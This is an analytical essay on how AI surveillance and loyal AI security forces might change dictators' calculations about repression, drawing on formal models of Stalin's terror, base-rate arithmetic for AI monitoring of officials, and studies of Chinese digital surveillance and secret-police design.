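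*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) turns Wintrobe's idea into a game between a ruler and an opposition. Neither knows whether the ruler is popular, but both can see whether people cheer him. People always cheer a popular ruler. They may also cheer an unpopular one, and are more likely to do so when the regime is more repressive. The ruler then decides whether to pay for a crackdown that would stop any challenge. If he doesn't, and the opposition challenges him, he survives only if he is popular.

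Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that he is popular. In a mild regime, where people would fake applause only 10 per cent of the time if he were unpopular, applause should raise his estimate to 87 per cent. In a harsh regime, where they would fake it 90 per cent of the time, it should raise his estimate only to 43 per cent. The harsh ruler would therefore order a crackdown if it meant giving up, say, a fifth of what power is worth to him, despite the 43 per cent chance that he was popular and had nothing to fear.

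A crackdown is harder in a less repressive regime, because fewer security forces are ready. In such a regime, the ruler may gamble that a crowd's cheers are sincere while his opponents gamble that they are not. Gehlbach and colleagues think Ceauşescu lost this gamble in 1989, when a crowd jeered him in the square where tens of thousands of Romanians had cheered his speech in 1968. The jeers visibly shocked him.

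A ruler could use AI to learn more about his subjects by reading their messages and listening to them at home. People who knew this would begin to hide their opinions even from their friends, though he might still learn something from AI analysis of their faces or habits. AI could also make his ignorance of their opinions matter less, since loyal AI soldiers would keep obeying him when a crowd gathered. He could then ignore 100 protesters in the street, unless he doubted the soldiers' loyalty, in which case he would still want to arrest the first person to protest.

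### Why a ruler might knowingly kill innocent people

*Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) uses a model to explain Stalin's terror, in which the ruler knows roughly how many enemies he has but not who they are. A revolt succeeds if enemies make up more than a certain share of the population, so he executes, imprisons or exiles people until the share falls to that level. His police label each person as an enemy or not, sometimes wrongly.

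Write *a* for the share of enemies in the population, *t* for the highest share the ruler can survive, and *s* for the share of real enemies among the people the police have labelled as enemies. The share of the population he has to remove is:

(*a* − *t*) / (*s* − *t*)

If one person in ten is a ruler's enemy and he can survive only one in twenty, the result depends heavily on how often the police are right.

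| How often the police label a person correctly | Share of the population removed | Share of the population removed though innocent |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 32.1% | 25.5% |
| 90% | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 5.8% | 0.5% |

If the police are right 90 per cent of the time, the dictator removes more people than he has enemies, and half of those he removes are innocent. He knowingly accepts this because he couldn't otherwise remove enough of his enemies. The journal version, *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (2011), makes this its central claim.

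The hopeful argument also fits the model. If *t* rises to 10 per cent, the ruler is safe with all his enemies alive and removes nobody. AI that could defeat any revolt would raise *t* to 100 per cent. But Gregory and colleagues treat *t* as a measure of how secure Stalin felt, so the terror would stop only if the ruler believed the AI could defeat any revolt.

They compared the model with records from the Soviet archives. In July 1937 the NKVD, Stalin's security police, gave each region quotas of people to shoot or imprison. Regions could ask for higher quotas, and the operation continued until November 1938.

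| Sentence | Original quota | Sentences passed |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 75,950 | 386,798 |
| Camp or prison | 193,000 | 380,599 |

Elsewhere Gregory and colleagues use a lower count of about 353,000 executions and 320,000 prison terms for this operation. Separate "national operations" against Poles, Germans and other minorities added about 247,000 executions and 97,000 prison terms. They also cite Khlevniuk's total of 1.4 million convictions and 687,000 people shot for the whole terror up to 1 November 1938.

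Stalin seems to have accepted openly that most victims would be innocent. According to a historian quoted by Gregory and colleagues, he said the purge of the party would achieve its goal "even if only 5 percent of those killed are truly enemies". During his 1930 campaign against the richer peasants, his government had complained when police punished the wrong people, and it had refused some regions' requests for higher quotas. Gregory and colleagues think this was because richer peasants were easy to recognise by their land and animals. The 1937 order instead listed vague groups such as "socially dangerous elements". The police convicted about a third of the people they arrested in 1930, but 85 per cent in 1937.

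This explanation fits the facts, but it would be hard to prove wrong, because there were only three campaigns and Gregory and colleagues estimated Stalin's fears from the same events they wanted to explain. They also give conflicting accounts of 1937. They argue that he was more secure than in 1930 because he now controlled the party, the army and the police, yet they also list 1937 among his periods of high insecurity. Neither account supports the claim that security brings mercy, since he either felt safer and still killed far more people, or felt less safe despite tightening his grip on the country.

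The model also leaves out the police's own motives. An NKVD officer who arrested too few people could fall under suspicion himself, and the head of the Ukrainian NKVD lost his job to a more fanatical man after arresting 160,000 people. Interrogators forced prisoners to name accomplices, so each arrest led to several more. Stalin could have stopped this at any time, and when he chose to, he ended it with a single decree.

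### When removing a suspect becomes cheap

A simple rule, meant only as an illustration, shows how AI could make a ruler safer and more dangerous at once. Let *q* be the chance that a suspect succeeds in a plot against the ruler, *L* the loss the ruler would suffer, and *c* what it costs him to remove the suspect. He removes the suspect when:

*q* × *L* > *c*

Before AI, *L* is 100, *q* is 1 per cent and *c* is 5. The expected loss from the suspect is 1, which is less than *c*, so the ruler spares him. AI then cuts *q* to 0.1 per cent and *c* to 0.05. The expected loss falls tenfold to 0.1, but *c* has fallen a hundredfold and is now the smaller of the two, so the ruler removes him.

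AI could lower *c*. The ruler would no longer need the suspect's work if a machine could do it, the suspect's friends could not take revenge, and his fellow officers could not respond to his removal with a coup, the way Pakistan's army did when Sharif dismissed its chief in 1999. But AI would not automatically lower the ruler's reluctance to hurt people. If having a suspect killed caused the ruler distress worth 0.2 on this scale, the ruler would spare him. Under AI-guaranteed power, a suspect's life might therefore depend mostly on the ruler's conscience.

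The result depends on the invented numbers. If AI cut *q* to 0.01 per cent instead, the expected loss would be 0.01 and the suspect would live. For most subjects *q* might fall almost to zero, because a farmer with no access to the AI would have practically no way to overthrow the ruler. But *q* is the ruler's own estimate, and it may be too high. Real governments seem to respond to signs of danger. MIT News reports that Chinese local governments bought significantly more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after local unrest.

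A longer life would raise *L*. In September 2025 a live broadcast picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping talking about organ transplants and claims that people might live to 150 (Law, 2026, *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*). A ruler of 73 who expected to live to 150 would have 77 years of power to lose instead of perhaps 15. If *L* grew in proportion, it would rise from 100 to about 513. The suspect whom the ruler spared before AI would then carry an expected loss of just over 5, so the ruler would remove him even at the old cost.

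Repression can raise *L* too. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression lowers the immediate threat to a dictator but raises what he stands to lose later. A ruler who has killed hundreds of people has more to fear from the next government than one who has killed nobody, so each killing can make the next seem more necessary.

### Ten plotters among 10,000 officials

Better information should save innocent people, but even a very accurate test produces many false alarms when plotters are rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 officials are plotting, and an AI monitor catches 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of innocent people.

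| | Number of officials | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 10 | 9.9 |
| Innocent | 9,990 | 99.9 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 110 |

Only 9 per cent of the suspects are guilty. If nobody had been plotting, the AI would still have flagged 100 people. The ruler will therefore see a long list of suspects every time he looks, and he can infer very little from its length about whether a plot exists.

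If a second check were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would leave about ten plotters and one innocent person on the list. But both checks will flag an official who works at night, avoids colleagues and moves money abroad because he is having an affair.

Whether the ruler checks people a second time depends on how much he loses by removing someone. If a plotter who is left alone has a 1 per cent chance of success, each person on the first list has a 0.09 per cent chance of overthrowing the ruler. With *L* at 100, leaving that person alone carries an expected loss of 0.09. A ruler who loses 5 with each removal would spare all 110 unless he learned more about them. A ruler who loses only 0.05 would do better to remove all 110 than to leave them alone, and better still to check them again first, because he would avoid the loss from removing about 99 innocent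 people. The smaller that loss is, the less he gains from the check, and a frightened ruler may feel that he can't wait for the result.

### What AI surveillance has achieved so far

China provides the best evidence of what AI monitoring can do for an autocracy. In Xinjiang, the government combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI-driven risk scores to monitor the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which reportedly links identity cards to people's physical characteristics and constantly scans for behaviour that might indicate instability. The authorities sometimes act on probabilistic results, which would mean they already treat some people as dangerous because they are on a list like the one of 110.

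*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance. It argues that governments can use the data for predictive policing and to repress people for what they might do.

It is less clear that prediction itself has improved. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can make repression cheaper and faster, at least in the short run, but argue that large-scale predictive control faces a binding constraint. The University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, an article about their research, adds that AI does not free authoritarian governments from uncertainty and forces dictators into risky trade-offs. The ruler in the example of the officials faces such a trade-off, because making the monitor less sensitive to reduce the 100 false alarms will also make it miss more of the ten plotters.

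Repression can also spoil the data AI learns from. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" and tests it with an AI experiment and Chinese censorship data. The AI censored less accurately as repression increased, especially during political crises, and more data did not easily fix the problem. Law explains that people who fear punishment say less or use puns and code words, so the AI sees fewer examples of real dissent. Human censors still judge the ambiguous cases.

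Yang found that data from freer countries can make censorship AI more accurate, although Law notes that slang on Chinese platforms differs from what people write abroad. A ruler of the whole world would have no free countries to collect data from.

Detecting plots might be even harder for an AI to learn than detecting forbidden opinions, because plots are rare and each is different. A regime that tortures suspects also fills its files with false confessions, so an AI trained on the NKVD's records of 1937 would learn to recognise the kind of person the NKVD arrested, whether or not that person had plotted anything.

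Surveillance has not stopped protest in China either. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) report in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that public dissent has kept rising as digital control has deepened, though they acknowledge that there might have been even more dissent without that control. Many of the protests concern unpaid wages, seized land or pollution, so they don't show that AI surveillance failed to find people trying to overthrow the government.

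China also still needs many people to run its surveillance. The China Leadership Monitor describes labour and organisation as the backbone of the country's surveillance system, with local officials and informants checking where listed individuals are. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan on internal security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1.19 trillion. Law adds that it is unclear whether AI has reduced this cost much.

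These studies describe today's systems. An AI capable of running a state could question all 110 suspects politely, check every alibi and follow each suspect for a year, at almost no cost. It would probably clear many more innocent people than current risk scores can. It would still have to judge what people intend to do, and some may not have decided yet.

Better information also doesn't lead rulers to treat everybody better. Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, compared Chinese counties as they introduced digital surveillance and found that targeted arrests rose while spending on public goods fell. Xu argues that monitoring helps a government identify its radical opponents, so it does less to win over everyone else. In Gregory and colleagues' model, good information reduces the number of victims once a ruler has chosen repression, but it also makes him more likely to choose repression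 over democracy. A ruler with limitless wealth might still pay for hospitals, but he wouldn't need to in order to stay safe.

### Divided police and violence against the public

Fear of a coup can hurt people who have nothing to do with coups, because it affects how a ruler organises his police. Greitens, in *Dictators and their Secret Police*, describes a "coercive dilemma" in which a ruler cannot fully protect himself against both coups and popular uprisings. A ruler who fears a coup does best with several rival forces, so that no commander is strong enough to overthrow him, and with recruits from a narrow group he trusts. A ruler who fears an uprising does best with a single force that has informants throughout society.

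Greitens finds that divided and exclusive security forces use more violence against the public. They gather worse information, so they can't easily pick out the few people organising opposition. Their agents also have more to gain from escalating violence than from limiting it. A single, broadly recruited force gathers better information, and relies more on surveillance and on stopping particular people before they act.

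In Chile, the army, navy, air force, national police and a new intelligence agency all carried out repression after the 1973 coup, with no authority to coordinate them. In 1977 the regime set up a single lead agency. Violence was high in the early years and fell later. Ferdinand Marcos kept several overlapping services in the Philippines, and state violence rose during his rule. The fall in Chile could have had other causes, since a regime that has already killed or exiled its main opponents has fewer left to kill. Greitens's account also rests mainly on detailed studies of only three countries, Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea.

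Police forces have also differed in how closely they could watch people. By Greitens's calculations, East Germany had one security officer or informant for every 67 people and North Korea one for every 40, while the Soviet Union had one for every 5,830. With AI systems doing the watching, a government could assign one to every person.

If the ruler trusted his AI, it could break the link between coups and violence. He would not have to choose between the two designs, because he could have one police service that knew everything and would never turn on him. AI police would have no tribe or region to favour, and they would not make extra arrests out of fear for their lives, as NKVD officers did.

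Suspicion could still lead to repression if the ruler feared the AI or the people who run it. He might split his AI police into several systems and keep them from sharing information, which would leave each with less data on the people it watched. He could also recreate the NKVD's incentives by accident. For example, if he replaced any system that reported fewer plots than the others, he would end up with the systems that reported the most, whether or not the plots were real.

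The ruler's early fears could have lasting effects. Greitens reports in the book's *Conclusion* that autocrats design their security forces around whichever threat seems greatest when they take power. A ruler who had seized power with a few engineers and officers would probably worry most about them, so he might begin with a divided system.

AI police would also never refuse to fire on a crowd, as human soldiers sometimes have. Even if they were usually less violent, they would carry out a massacre on the ruler's orders.

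### Whether a frightened ruler would have to be cruel

A ruler who fears someone wants to make that person harmless, and killing is only one way to do that. He could revoke an engineer's access, move him to a pleasant town far from any data centre, and have an AI listen to everything the engineer says. The insecure leaders in the laboratory experiments did something similar when they put a talented colleague alone in a room. Sudduth's records of purges also include many dismissals and demotions.

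The removal rule can include these options. Suppose a suspect has a 0.1 per cent chance of overthrowing the ruler if left alone, and each way of dealing with him causes the ruler some loss and leaves some chance of overthrow. The ruler's total expected loss is the loss from the measure itself plus the remaining chance of overthrow multiplied by *L*. The figures are again invented.

| Measure | Cost to the ruler | Danger that remains | Total if *L* is 100 | Total if *L* is 1,000 | Total if *L* is 10,000 |
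|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Watch him | 0.01 | 5% | **0.015** | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Isolate him | 0.02 | 1% | 0.021 | **0.03** | 0.12 |
| Kill him | 0.05 | 0% | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.05** |

A ruler with 100 to lose watches the suspect, one with 1,000 to lose isolates him, and one with 10,000 to lose kills him. Cheap surveillance can therefore save lives by giving the ruler an alternative to killing, but it appeals to him less as he has more to lose or finds small risks harder to bear. A ruler who expected to live for centuries might care a great deal about the last 1 per cent of the danger.

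Milder measures can also be reversed, an advantage the table leaves out. If the ruler later learns that a man he isolated was innocent, he can release him. A ruler who is unsure of his own judgement should value this, but one who is certain he has found a traitor will not.

### Whom he would target

A frightened ruler might leave most of the population alone. AI would take away ordinary people's power to overthrow him, so a rational ruler would mainly fear possible heirs and the few people with command access. If 200 people could command the AI, he could watch them all constantly and ignore the other 50 million. Those 200 might live miserably, but there would be no mass repression like Stalin's Great Terror.

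Past rulers often extended their suspicion to people close to those they feared. Stalin had the wives of several of his closest associates arrested, including Polina Zhemchuzhina, who was married to his deputy Vyacheslav Molotov. Gregory and colleagues suggest that serving loyally after such an arrest was the ultimate test for a ruler who demanded absolute loyalty. If each of the 200 had 20 relatives and close friends, the ruler would have 4,000 more people to suspect.

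Fear of foreign enemies could lead a ruler to suspect many more people. With war approaching, Stalin feared that minorities near the border would help an invader, and the national operations targeted people largely for their ethnicity. Gregory and colleagues describe the information behind these operations as extremely good, because passports recorded nationality. But knowing that a man is Polish doesn't show that he is a spy. The police even got nationality wrong. Of the 4,142 people they arrested in the Perm region as part of the German operation, only 390 were German. A national ruler could use AI to identify nationality correctly and still persecute a whole people. A world ruler would have no foreign enemies, but he could still suspect a region that had once resisted him.

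The ruler might also fear what an unknown person could invent. A gifted student with a hidden computer might build a rival AI, or a biologist might make a weapon that could kill the ruler in his bunker. Any particular subject would have only a tiny chance of doing this, but the ruler couldn't know who would, so he would have a reason to watch everyone.

Control that is easy for the ruler can therefore be severe and cover all his subjects. Gregory and colleagues calculate that the executions and camp sentences of 1930–32 and 1937–38 affected about 1.5 per cent of Soviet adults. An AI could control the whole population for as long as the ruler lived, listening to every conversation, deciding who may study chemistry and stopping any three people from meeting without permission. The ruler would not have to kill anyone, so he might think of himself as merciful.

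The removal rule counts only a measure's downsides for the ruler, so his subjects' suffering matters only if he cares about it. With *L* at 100, a measure that reduces his chance of overthrow by one in a million is worth 0.0001 to him. If using the AI to ban private conversation had downsides for him smaller than that, a frightened ruler who cared nothing for his subjects would do it, even if it made 50 million people unhappy.
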